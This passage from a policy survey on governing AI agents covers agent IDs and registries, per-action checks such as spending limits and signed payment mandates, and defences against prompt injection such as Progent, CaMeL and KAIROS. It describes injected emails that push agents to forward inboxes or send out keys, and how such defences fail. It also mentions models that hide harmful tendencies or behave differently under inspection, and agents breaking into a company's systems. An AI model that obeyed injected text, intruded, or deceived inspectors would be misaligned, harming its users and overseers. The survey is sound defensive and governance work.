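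After its ID is revoked, an agent keeps running on the retailer's computers and can still deal with any service that doesn't check IDs. Its sub-agents also lose access if services check the whole chain. The principal can start another copy with a new ID, so a supplier that no longer trusts the retailer has to block the whole company.

### How a registry differs from an ID

An agent shows its ID to whoever it is dealing with. A registry is a separate record where officials or businesses can look up an agent and find someone answerable for it. For cars, the number plate is the ID and the vehicle register is the registry. If agents had a registry but no IDs, a supplier could confirm that a retailer had registered a purchasing agent, but not that it was dealing with that agent. If they had IDs but no registry, the supplier would have to rely on whichever company had vouched for the retailer.

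At a minimum, registrants would have to name a responsible person or company, give an address for legal papers, and keep both up to date. Deciding what to register is harder. If the law required an entry for each instance, the 100 retailers in the example would need 4,000 entries. The fictional home assistant and its seventeen copies would need eighteen, and most of the copies might be gone before anyone read their entries.

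It seems more practical to register each principal or agent provider once and let it issue IDs to its own instances. The register in the example would then need only 100 entries. But removing a retailer from the register would cut off all its agents, so the authorities would still need individual IDs to act against just one.

### Registration as legal infrastructure

Hadfield compares agents with companies. A company doing business in an American state must register there and name someone to accept legal papers at a given address. A customer with a claim can then sue the company without tracking down its shareholders. Hadfield argues that agents that act in markets with little supervision will need the same kind of public, lasting and traceable identification.

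A government can start building a register before it decides who is liable for what agents do, because claimants need one whether the law holds a person or company liable or the agent itself. A legislature might make the user or the developer of the underlying model liable, and the register would then link the agent to that person or company. Hadfield also sees a reasonable chance that agents will eventually need to own property, make contracts and be sued in their own names. They would then have to hold assets or insurance to meet claims, and the register would link each agent to its assets.

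The people and businesses that deal with agents would do much of the enforcement. Employers already face penalties for failing to check that a new worker may legally work, as do banks for failing to check that a business customer is registered. If anyone dealing with an agent had a similar duty to check its registration, officials could remove most of the agent's economic value by withdrawing that registration. Hadfield calls this a form of "off-switch". A private scheme would have less reach, because it binds only its members and the parties to a transaction. For instance, a photographer whose pictures an agent has copied may have no contract with anyone in the scheme.

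The comparison with companies has limits. Companies usually last for years, whereas software can start thousands of agents in minutes. Company registers also include shell companies with no assets. If an agent's principal is a shell company, a supplier with an unpaid bill can find out where to send legal papers, but there are no assets to pay the bill. Hadfield mentions assets and insurance as requirements for agents with legal personhood, but requiring principals to have insurance might be just as useful.

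Hadfield also supports model-level controls. She, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national register of frontier models in 2023. Developers would confidentially tell the government what computing power and data they used to build a model, and what they knew about its risks.

Chan and colleagues, whose 2025 paper Hadfield co-wrote, are more tentative about making IDs compulsory. In their 2024 paper, they recommend limited experiments in settings where agents can do the most damage, such as making large payments and contacting people. They say that agents without IDs should still have access to services, although a service might limit how many requests those agents can make.

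In a 2025 proposal, Chan and colleagues distinguish an agent's ID from the identity binding and certification it can carry. Identity binding means confirming who a person or company is and linking them to an agent or its actions. Certification means making, checking and revoking claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how much autonomy it has. A bank might insist on identity binding, while a hospital might care more about a certificate showing how an agent handles patients' data.

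### Government registers

Estonia announced in June 2026 that it would be the first country to give AI agents personal ID numbers. With these IDs, people would not have to give a bot their entire digital identity, according to Stan (2026) in *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers*. Ilves (2026) explains in *Built for Delegation* that the plan extends Estonia's existing system of delegated authority and grants agents no legal personhood, despite some headlines about legal rights for bots.

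Under Estonia's plan, a person would register an "agent code" in a shared register, where the authorities could check on whose behalf an agent was acting. The government originally meant to include companies and allow several agents per person. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reported in October that the first stage had been narrowed to one agent per person, so the retailer in the example could not register any of its 40 agents at that stage. Estonia's cabinet approved the bill on 12 November (Teige, *Estonia’s Code for AI*, 2026), but it needs parliament's approval to become law.

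In the United States, Warner's AI AGENT Act would create a registry at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, that lists providers of agents rather than the agents themselves. Under the June draft, providers would have to register before their agents could use the special interfaces that large platforms would have to maintain. The FTC could let providers register by vouching for themselves, and the FTC or a recognised certification body would evaluate each registration within 180 days. People who ran agents for themselves would also count as providers.

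The FTC could remove a provider from the register if one of its agents broke the rules. If that provider served a million people, they could all lose access because some of its agents were faulty. The draft covers only platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers, so a paper-bag wholesaler would be too small to be covered.

Warner introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Like the bills on frontier models, it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

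Existing AI registers mostly cover things other than agents. New York's RAISE Act requires large frontier developers to register by 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Hadfield notes that China has registers for algorithms and chatbots.

### Technical standards

If every supplier, bank and agent provider used its own form of ID, an agent would need a different one for each business. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a U.S. government agency, is working on guidance. Its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the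 paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

NIST's project would cover delegation and the logging of agents' actions. The law firm Hogan Lovells points out that it would leave out external agents from untrusted sources, at least at first. The project would therefore be more useful to a company managing its own agents than to a supplier dealing with a stranger's agent for the first time, which is the situation that worries Hadfield.

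On 27 October NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a blog series on how agents prove their identity and obtain permissions. The post is guidance, so it doesn't require anyone to issue or check an ID.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, discussed agent identity in several sessions at its November meeting in San Francisco. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that the working groups on OAuth and on identity for running software met jointly and considered whether OAuth's software identifiers refer to the program or to one running copy. People have not always been precise about the difference. If an identifier refers to the program, a supplier can't use it to tell the retailer's 40 agents apart. Another session covered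 delegation and tracing what agents do.

The technology in use is well behind these plans. The OpenID Foundation (2026), an industry body that develops login standards, told NIST that identity systems do not yet provide results as detailed as people and agents expect. In August Doug Cossa, a U.S. intelligence official, said that the federal government lacked a unified system for establishing AI agents' identities across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

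### Agents that nobody registers

A fraudster has no reason to register an agent. Proponents usually reply that services can refuse agents that don't identify themselves. This works best when the agent needs something, such as a bank transfer or a phone line, from a business that can refuse to provide it. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require banks to ask for IDs when agents make large transactions.

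A service can't refuse an unidentified agent unless it can tell that the visitor is an agent. CAPTCHAs, the tests that websites use to keep out bots, are unreliable. An agent can also control its user's web browser and look like the user, and Davis Wright Tremaine says that the AI AGENT Act doesn't address this. The bill would give agents a separate entrance to each platform, but an agent that passes for a person could still use the ordinary one. Chan and colleagues propose making the separate entrance more attractive, for example by letting agents send more requests through it. That incentive weakens as agents get better at using ordinary websites.

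Businesses may not want to refuse unidentified agents either, because a supplier that does could lose their orders to a rival. This is a good reason for Hadfield's proposed legal duty to check. The duty would be hard on honest people who run agents on their own computers, unless they had an easy way to get an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest a service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which automated the issuing of security certificates for websites. Some dishonest users would still get through by borrowing someone else's ID.

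Refusing access only works on agents that ask for it. In July, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems by exploiting numerous vulnerabilities, and an ID check at the login page doesn't stop an intruder who gets in another way. It also wouldn't stop someone from getting weapons advice from a model on a home computer. The reply is convincing for payments and accounts but not for hacking or dangerous information.

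### The people behind the agents

An agent's activities can reveal a lot about its user. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An airline that sees the whole instruction learns much more than it would if the person visited its website. If the agent shows the same ID everywhere, businesses can combine what they know about the user.

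Governments could misuse IDs by forcing deployers to reveal who is behind an agent. Chan and colleagues warn that a loss of anonymity could discourage whistleblowers and endanger people. Records of which services an agent uses would also help attackers decide where to plant misleading instructions for it.

Supporters of IDs reply that a trusted intermediary could hold the person's name and release it only under set conditions, as internet providers can do in a criminal investigation. A website might learn from the ID only that a real person is responsible for the agent. Flanagan adds that a service can often confirm that an agent is authorized to do something without knowing who authorized it.

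But some of the benefits of IDs depend on linking an agent's activities. Several forums can connect their reports of a malfunctioning agent only if they can tell it is the same agent, which could also let them build a profile of its user. An intermediary could give the agent a different ID for each service and match the incident reports itself. The services would then learn less, but the intermediary would know every service the user visited, making it a tempting target for hackers and governments.

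Companies lose much less privacy than individuals do when their agents are identified. The retailer's name already appears on its orders, and an agent buying paper bags reveals little about anyone's private life. It would make sense to require named IDs from businesses first and let individuals use pseudonyms except for large payments. Estonia's first stage instead starts with individuals and leaves out companies, although registration would be optional.

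### A known agent can still do harm

The misled agent at shop 17 has a valid ID, its principal is a real company, its permissions cover ordering supplies, and each order is below $500. A supplier could check all four and still accept orders for the wrong goods.

An ID can weaken security if people trust it too much. Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent officials 11 pages of criticism of the agent-code plan. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, said registration alone would not make an agent secure, according to Daily Baltic. Ansper wanted agents to have authentication and signing methods as strong as those of an Estonian ID card. If people gave broad authority to agents with weaker protection, the country's overall security could fall.

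One reply is to put evidence of safety in the ID. An auditor might examine an agent's recent history for signs of hijacking and add a certificate if it found none. The certificate would be only as reliable as the auditor, who would also see everything the agent had been doing. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't carry out the checks it claimed to make. Benjamin Edelman found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. Less reputable sites may have had more to gain from a certificate.

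The other reply is that people take more care when they have to answer for their agents. If the retailer has to pay for its agents' mistakes, it has a reason to limit their permissions and watch what they buy. This depends on the law making someone pay. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the AI AGENT Act doesn't specify who bears the loss when an authenticated agent exceeds its authority. If someone asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books one that costs much more than they expected, the customer, the hotel, the platform or the agent's provider could bear the cost.

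Even a clear liability rule works mainly through the threat of having to pay afterwards. That may be enough when money can fix the harm, as with a hotel bill or a delivery of the wrong paper bags. It is a weak safeguard against an agent that deletes a hospital's records, because knowing whom to sue doesn't restore them.

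## The case for checking each action

An agent with a valid ID can still delete a hospital's records, but an action check could block the deletion. Supporters of action-level controls want such checks wherever an agent can do something damaging or hard to undo, and they care much less about which model or agent is taking the action.

### Judging the act, whatever the reasoning

Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) observes in *Governing Actions, Not Agents* that institutions already govern some powerful people, such as doctors, judges and financial officers, by setting requirements for their consequential acts rather than monitoring how they reason. In the United States, a doctor who wants to prescribe a controlled drug needs a verified patient record, a check for dangerous interactions with other drugs, and a valid registration with the Drug Enforcement Administration. Each piece of evidence comes from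 a separate source.

A check on an AI agent's action can also work regardless of why the agent attempts it. If shop 17's purchasing agent tries to place a $620 order, a payment system with a $500 limit sends the order to a person, whether a dishonest supplier misled the agent, the model made an arithmetic mistake or the shop really needs the goods. The retailer could switch to another company's model and keep the same rule. Nobody has to predict what the model can do, which is the hard part of testing models before release.

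Action checks are also precise. In the purchasing example, turning off a hosted model would stop about 100,000 orders a day, and revoking one agent's ID would stop 25. An action check can stop one order and let the rest through.

The comparison with doctors has a weakness, because society controls doctors as well as prescriptions. The registration in Salfeld-Nebgen's example attaches to the doctor, who has also been through medical school and could go to prison for selling prescriptions. An AI agent has no career to lose, so the comparison is a good argument for checking actions but a weaker one for relying on those checks alone.

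### Permitted tools and permitted inputs

The simplest check is a list of tools the agent may use. The purchasing agent needs a catalogue, an order form and an email account, but it doesn't need a tool for changing suppliers' bank details. If that tool isn't on the list, a misleading email can't persuade the agent to use it.

Researchers often test such lists on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Some of the emails and documents in these tasks contain an attacker's instructions, which is called indirect prompt injection. The tests measure how often the attacker succeeds and how often the agent finishes its user's task.

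One defence, tool filtering, has a model read the task in advance and remove the tools that seem unnecessary. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), filtering cut successful attacks from 45.7% to 6.5%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. *NOMOS* (2026) reports a worse result in a different AgentDojo setup, where 11.8% of attacks still succeeded. Completion of ordinary tasks fell from 79.2% to 58.3% because the filter removed tools they needed. Both tests were small, but they suggest that the effect on ordinary tasks depends on how well someone can guess in advance what a task requires.

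A list of allowed tools also permits every use of each tool on it. An agent with an order form can order anything from anyone, so the next step is to limit the inputs. The retailer might limit the form to approved suppliers and certain products. *NOMOS*, which turns written policies into checks on each tool call, stopped every attack in its test. The completion rate for ordinary tasks fell by 8.3 percentage points, less than half the drop from tool filtering.

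Input limits can also be too strict. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a banking agent that could pay only known payees. No attack succeeded in 20 trials, but completion of ordinary tasks fell from 100% to 80% because the check blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. The two 2026 models in the test had also resisted all the attacks without any added defence, so the limit produced no measured gain in security. Twenty trials of one kind of attack can't show that either model is safe, but as models get better at resisting attacks, a check like this prevents fewer of them and still blocks the same legitimate payments.

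### Spending limits and signed mandates

A spending limit is an input limit on the amount. Suppose the retailer's payment system also has a list of approved suppliers. It would handle four orders from shop 17 as follows:

| Order | Supplier | Amount | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paper bags | Approved | $480 | Passes |
| Paper bags | Approved | $620 | Goes to a person |
| Paper bags | Unknown | $480 | Blocked |
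| Wrong goods | Approved but dishonest | $480 | Passes |

The last order gets through because neither rule covers what the agent is buying. A list of permitted products would catch it, if the retailer kept the list up to date.

These checks protect the retailer only if every order goes through its own payment system. When an agent shops elsewhere, the seller and the bank need proof of what the buyer allowed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, supplies this proof as signed mandates.

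AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how an agent can pay while its user is away. An employee of the retailer would first approve a set of limits on a screen that involves no language model. The signed limits form an "open" mandate, which also names the agent's cryptographic key. Later the agent puts together an order, and the supplier signs a record of its contents. The agent then signs a "closed" mandate for that one order.

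The company that provides the payment credentials compares the closed mandate with the employee's limits before it releases the payment. The supplier makes a similar comparison before it accepts the order. A digital fingerprint ties the mandate to the order the supplier signed, so the agent can't get approval for paper bags and use it to buy laptops. Deterministic code has to make these comparisons, because the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker.

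According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the limits can cover the amount, the permitted payees and the acceptable items. If the limit is $500 and an order comes to $620, the supplier or the credential provider can return an error that brings the employee back to approve it.

AP2 also has a budget limit, which adds each new payment to the earlier ones under the same mandate. The retailer could sign a mandate with a $5,000 budget for each shop every morning. An agent could then place ten $500 orders, but an eleventh would fail. The most that all 40 agents could spend in a day would fall from $500,000 to $200,000. A budget is harder to check than a limit on one order because someone has to keep a reliable record of earlier payments.

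The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is still developing. Google announced in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that it was handing AP2 to the alliance, an industry association that develops login standards. The alliance is using AP2 as a starting point for payment specifications, in a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa. Version 0.2 of AP2 doesn't cover one shopping agent passing its mandate to another.

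### Pre-trade limits on stock markets

American stockbrokers have had to check each order for more than a decade. The Market Access Rule, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, applies to brokers that give customers or their own trading programs access to an exchange. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires controls designed to prevent orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds, for each customer and for the broker as a whole, and orders that appear to be mistakes. Under the SEC's adopting release on govinfo, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, so it can't leave them to a customer's trading software.

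On 1 August 2012 the broker Knight Capital showed what can happen when the limits are inadequate. UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule* explains that some orders triggered a coding defect in the firm's automated order router, which then couldn't recognise when orders had been filled. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the router sent 4 million unintended ones in 45 minutes and traded more than 397 million shares, according to City AM's *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013). The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) puts the loss at more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

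A limit on the size of each order would probably not have helped, because the average order was only about 100 shares. A cap on the total, like AP2's budget limit, could have stopped the router early.

The rule was already in force when Knight failed. The SEC (2013) found that the firm lacked adequate safeguards and had not properly reviewed how well its controls worked. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule. Compliance Week adds that in its review, Knight had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, instead of asking how the router might malfunction. In *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, still lists firms that set limits at unreasonable levels or can't justify them. The precedent shows that a government can require action checks across a whole industry, whatever software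 places the orders, though someone still has to choose sensible limits and test them.

### Evidence from independent sources

A check can enforce a spending limit using only the details of the order. Other decisions depend on facts that the agent's request doesn't contain. If an agent asks to deploy new software, for example, the tool call shows the software's name and destination, but not whether it passed its tests.

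Salfeld-Nebgen proposes independent attestation for such cases, meaning that separate authorities sign statements about the relevant facts. A "hub" makes the decision, and the agent acts as a courier that collects the evidence. The agent has no credentials for deploying the software itself. In the deployment example:

1. The agent declares that it wants to deploy the software. The hub gives this request a random identifier and lists the evidence it needs.
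2. The agent contacts three services: the testing system, the code-review system and the security scanner. Each one signs a statement containing its findings, the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The hub checks the signatures, confirms that every statement belongs to this request and hasn't expired, and makes sure none is missing.
4. The hub applies a fixed rule. The tests must have passed and covered at least 80% of the code, at least two reviewers must have approved it, no review comments may be unresolved, and the scanner must have found no critical or high-severity flaws.
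5. If the software meets every condition, the hub deploys it or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so. Otherwise it refuses. It records the decision and the evidence in a log that reveals later tampering.

In the example, the testing system reports coverage of 94.2%. If only one reviewer had approved the code, the hub would still refuse. The agent can't forge a second approval because it doesn't have the review system's signing key, and it can't reuse an approval from an earlier request because the identifier wouldn't match.

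The retailer could apply the same method to changes in suppliers' bank details. It might require a signed confirmation from the supplier's registered contact and another from the bank that the account belongs to the supplier. A misleading email to shop 17's agent would not provide either confirmation.

An action can also change between approval and execution. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying permission to the exact final action, including the amount and recipient of a transfer, and letting the agent use it only once. In each of 100 trials of a prototype, exactly one of 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same permission succeeded. This suggests the method can prevent accidental double payments, though the prototype ran in one computer's memory and not in a real bank.

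Salfeld-Nebgen describes a working prototype but no experiments on how much harm it prevents, and admits several limits:

- **False evidence.** The hub can verify that the testing system signed a statement, but not that the statement is true. An attacker who steals the system's key can approve anything that depends on it.
- **Facts that change.** A researcher may discover a flaw just after the scan. Expiry times shorten the gap between the check and the action but can't close it.
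- **Ungoverned actions.** The hub protects only the actions that an organisation has put under its control. If the retailer forgets to include refunds, the agent can issue them without any evidence.
- **Bad rules and bad purposes.** The hub will faithfully apply a foolish rule. It also can't tell whether the agent's request matches what its principal wanted, or whether a series of legitimate steps adds up to something harmful.

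Collecting several signed statements also takes time. Salfeld-Nebgen thinks this is worthwhile for high-stakes actions but perhaps not for routine ones. A retailer with 1,000 small orders a day would probably use spending limits for the orders and require signed statements only for changes to bank details.

### Progent

Writing rules for every possible task by hand would be slow. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write them and ordinary software to enforce them. The model reads the user's task and lists the permitted tools and inputs. The software then blocks any tool call the rules don't allow.

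In one example of how Progent works, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first the agent may only search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes rules that let the agent read 20 emails and send a Slack message. One of the 20 emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the attempt, and the agent can still finish the summary.

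The attacker's email might also cause the rule-writing model to add permission to send email. Progent therefore uses a logic solver to compare each new set of rules with the old one. New rules take effect automatically unless they allow more than the old ones, in which case a human or an automated system has to approve them. Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, Progent lowered the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that task completion on AgentDojo fell slightly without an attack, from 79.4% to 76.3%, and rose under attack, from 54.0% to 61.3%. Completion probably rose under attack because an agent that follows an attacker's instructions often abandons its user's task.

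These results come from a setting that automatically approved every request for wider permissions, which effectively switched off the solver's safeguard. Shi and colleagues chose this setting to represent a careless user. Most of the protection must therefore have come from the rule-writing model, which usually didn't add what the attacker wanted. When a person reviewed the rules, no attacks succeeded.

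Progent did worse in later tests by other groups. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that at least 20 of 629 attacks, or about 3%, got past it. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026), which used a different model as the agent, found that 11.5% did. Both groups were comparing Progent with their own designs and may have set it up less well than its creators would have. Even in the *KAIROS* test, Progent prevented about three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

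### CaMeL

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, keeps untrusted text from the model that plans the agent's actions. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it after two and a half years of what he called "alarmingly little progress" against these attacks.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a "privileged" model sees the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps. A "quarantined" model reads emails and web pages but can't use any tools. If a retailer asks for paper bags at the price in a supplier's latest email, the program might fetch the email, have the quarantined model extract the price, and place the order if the price is below $500. An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step, because the program was written before the email was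 read.

The email can still contain a false price. CaMeL therefore tracks where each value came from and applies security policies before each tool call. If untrusted text would determine something sensitive, such as who receives a payment, CaMeL can block the action or ask the user to confirm it, as TechSpot describes.

CaMeL is much more secure than Progent but completes far fewer tasks. In *SecureClaw*'s test, none of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while Progent and SecureClaw each completed 59. Hempel and colleagues found that 0.2% of attacks on CaMeL succeeded and that it completed 38.0% of ordinary tasks, while an agent without a defence completed 82.7%. They also cite its designers' finding that CaMeL uses almost three times as many tokens as an ordinary agent.

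Part of the problem is that the privileged model has to plan everything before it sees any data. It can't safely follow Alice's to-do list, because the steps are in an email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the loss in CaMeL's original evaluation comparatively modest, so the results of later tests may partly reflect different models and setups. They also found that the loss from their own extension of CaMeL tended to shrink as the underlying model improved. Hempel and colleagues used GPT-4.1, which is old by December 2026 standards, and a current model might write much better plans.

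### Newer designs

Several groups have extended CaMeL in 2026. One of them, Peters-Gill and colleagues, showed that its guarantee can fail when one protected agent passes untrusted text to another as an instruction. The attack success rate was still only 0.2%, compared with 12.9% without CaMeL. Their version keeps instructions separate from data when agents communicate, and no attacks on it succeeded.

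*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the CaMeL design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planning model writes a program with many branches to cover what might appear, such as a cookie banner. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. An attacker can't add steps to the program, but can still use a fake button to send the agent down the wrong branch.

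Progent and CaMeL inspect calls to a known set of tools, but an agent that can write and run its own script may be able to act without calling any of them. In *KAIROS*, Hempel and colleagues instead run the whole agent inside a sealed virtual machine, so every file change and network request has to pass a monitor outside the machine.

The monitor can also postpone a decision. Suppose an agent is setting up a software project and finds an online guide with instructions to install a script that runs automatically. The script might be useful or malicious. KAIROS holds the change in a temporary copy and lets the agent continue. If the script then tries to send out a private key, the monitor blocks the request, and a second language model, which reviews postponed changes, discards the script. When the agent needs an immediate response to a request, the monitor can't postpone the decision and has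 to decide whether to allow the request before sending it.

Hempel and colleagues compared the designs on AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as the agent:

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| KAIROS | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

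In a test where KAIROS refused everything its fixed rules couldn't approve, its completion rate on ordinary tasks fell to 42.7%, with no clear gain in security. The fixed rules therefore provided most of the security, and the second model made the system usable.

On a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, KAIROS cut the attack success rate from 37.8% to 1.7%. But the agent completed only 37.1% of its tasks under attack, compared with 55.5% without a defence, because later steps often depended on changes that the monitor was holding. In a separate test, attackers who could adapt their instructions to the defence succeeded 8.8% of the time, down from 52.4% against an undefended agent. Most AI agents handle messier tasks than AgentDojo's, so these two tests are probably a better guide to real use than the table.

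### Rules that suit an action check

Some rules are much easier to check than others. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) discusses a company whose purchasing agent may buy only from approved vendors and needs human approval above €5,000. Both rules suit an action check because the relevant facts are available before each purchase and the answer is clear. The company also wants its agent to rank suppliers fairly. Koch would leave that to the system's designers, auditors and human reviewers, because fairness takes judgement and may become apparent only across many rankings.

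The form of an action also affects how easily it can be checked. The effect of a request to send $480 to a named supplier is clear, but an agent that controls a mouse may only ask to click at a certain point on the screen, which could place an order, delete a file or close a window. Foerster and colleagues note that this makes policies on individual actions hard to apply. The retailer could avoid the problem by giving its agents an order form instead of a web browser, but then they could buy only from suppliers that accept the form.

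Checking actions can't stop harm that lies in the agent's answer, such as weapons advice, because there is no harmful action to block. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that affect only text from Progent's scope, and Hempel and colleagues exclude them from KAIROS's.

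## The case for regulating companies or uses instead

Some people would aim the law mainly at companies or uses rather than at models, agents or actions. One proposal is to regulate the large companies that develop AI, because many dangers depend on how a company behaves as a whole. Another is to regulate particular uses of AI, such as hiring or lending, because the same output can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. In the purchasing example, a company-based law would probably apply to the model's developer and not to the 100 retailers. A use-based law would apply mainly to the retailers, if it covered ordering supplies at all.

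### Why regulate the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI developer is more like a bank than a drug maker, because it keeps changing its products and one failure can affect many of them. For example, a developer might use a model with hidden harmful tendencies to train new models or watch for intruders. A pill doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so American regulators examine each drug. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its procedures fail, so many rules apply to the bank as a whole.

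Several of the dangers that advocates of regulating companies describe don't come from any one model's properties. A foreign government could steal a training method and build a powerful model of its own, or a disloyal employee could sabotage a company's safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. One might be a very capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and the other a much weaker model that has that knowledge. A rule on the company could cover how it stores and combines its models.

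Regulating the company also makes it less important to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune models, combine them and give them tools, so a law that requires a report on each new model has to specify how much change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a developer could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found. It would also report any decision likely to increase capability or risk substantially, whatever it called the result. They don't say how strict the law should be, and their examples range from public disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear power plants face.

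Brundage adds practical reasons to regulate companies. How easily a thief can steal a model's weights depends partly on how quickly the company updates its software and whether staff can open work accounts on personal phones. Company policies also change less often than products. When Brundage wrote the essay, Anthropic had publicly updated its safety policy at most four times, while each leading developer had launched more than four systems. Inspectors with limited time might therefore learn more by checking whether a company follows its policy than by rushing to test every release.

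Brundage also describes a "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose vehicles behaved differently during emissions tests. If a developer has a strong reason to cheat, an inspector who sees only a system can't be sure it is the one the company uses. Internal documents, interviews and whistleblowers might reveal which one it uses. A better test doesn't help if the company supplies the wrong model, so this seems a good reason to look beyond models.

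### Spending as a trigger

The sample law in Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimated in 2025 that five to ten American companies were developing AI at the frontier. They expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, which can miss small but capable models. A law that applied only after a developer found a dangerous ability in one of its models would give the developer a reason not to look for one, and a spending threshold avoids this problem.

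The July text of the FRONTIER Act bases its tiers on both training compute and company finances. No tier applies until a company starts training a model above the 10^26 threshold. The middle tier covers companies with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor, defended the tiers by saying the law shouldn't treat every developer the same way, according to Ripon Advance.

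The two approaches can give quite different results for hypothetical companies:

| Company | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger | July FRONTIER text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spends $1.5 billion a year; largest model took 5 × 10^25 operations | Applies | Does not apply |
| Spends $400 million a year and earns $200 million; largest model took 2 × 10^26 | Does not apply | Middle tier |
| Spends $2 billion a year and earns nothing; largest model took 3 × 10^26 | Applies | Lowest tier |
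| Retailer that spends $50,000 fine-tuning a downloaded model | Does not apply | Lowest tier at most |

The company with no revenue is a worrying case, since it could be a laboratory that keeps its best model for its own research. Under the July text, it would have to report serious incidents but would not need a safety framework, an annual audit or regular reports on risks from internal use. The retailer's position is unclear because the bill doesn't plainly say whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's model has "trained" a frontier model.

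A developer might try to avoid a spending trigger by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that such a trick would be obvious. The FRONTIER Act adds together the revenue and spending of affiliates, but the U.S. House text defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary". A literal reading could exclude a subsidiary that the developer owns directly, though the omission looks like a drafting mistake.

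### Who company rules leave out

A high spending threshold deliberately leaves out small companies, including some that could do serious harm. Gardhouse and colleagues criticize California's and New York's frontier AI laws, which focus on large developers, for this gap. A small company can build a capable agent on another company's model, and someone who downloads the weights can run them for a tiny fraction of what the developer spent on training.

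Regulating companies only partly covers foreign developers. The July FRONTIER text applies to entities operating in American interstate or foreign commerce, so it could reach a foreign company that sells access to its model in the United States. It would be much harder to enforce against a company that publishes model weights from abroad and has no American office or assets.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their proposal would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread far beyond the largest companies, but they argue that frontier companies would still create unusual risks and need their own rules. If only a manageable number of smaller firms had a dangerous ability, legislators could write separate company rules for them. If almost anyone could have it, governments might consider restricting the possession and use of powerful models, though this would seriously harm personal liberty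 and might achieve little. Ball and Ramakrishnan would also invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly with frontier models.

They say they have no very good answer for how to regulate the remaining risks. They would keep some rules on models and uses, and present company-based regulation as a proposal that needs more work. How much this gap matters depends on how soon dangerous abilities reach models that anyone can download.

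### Why safety depends on the setting

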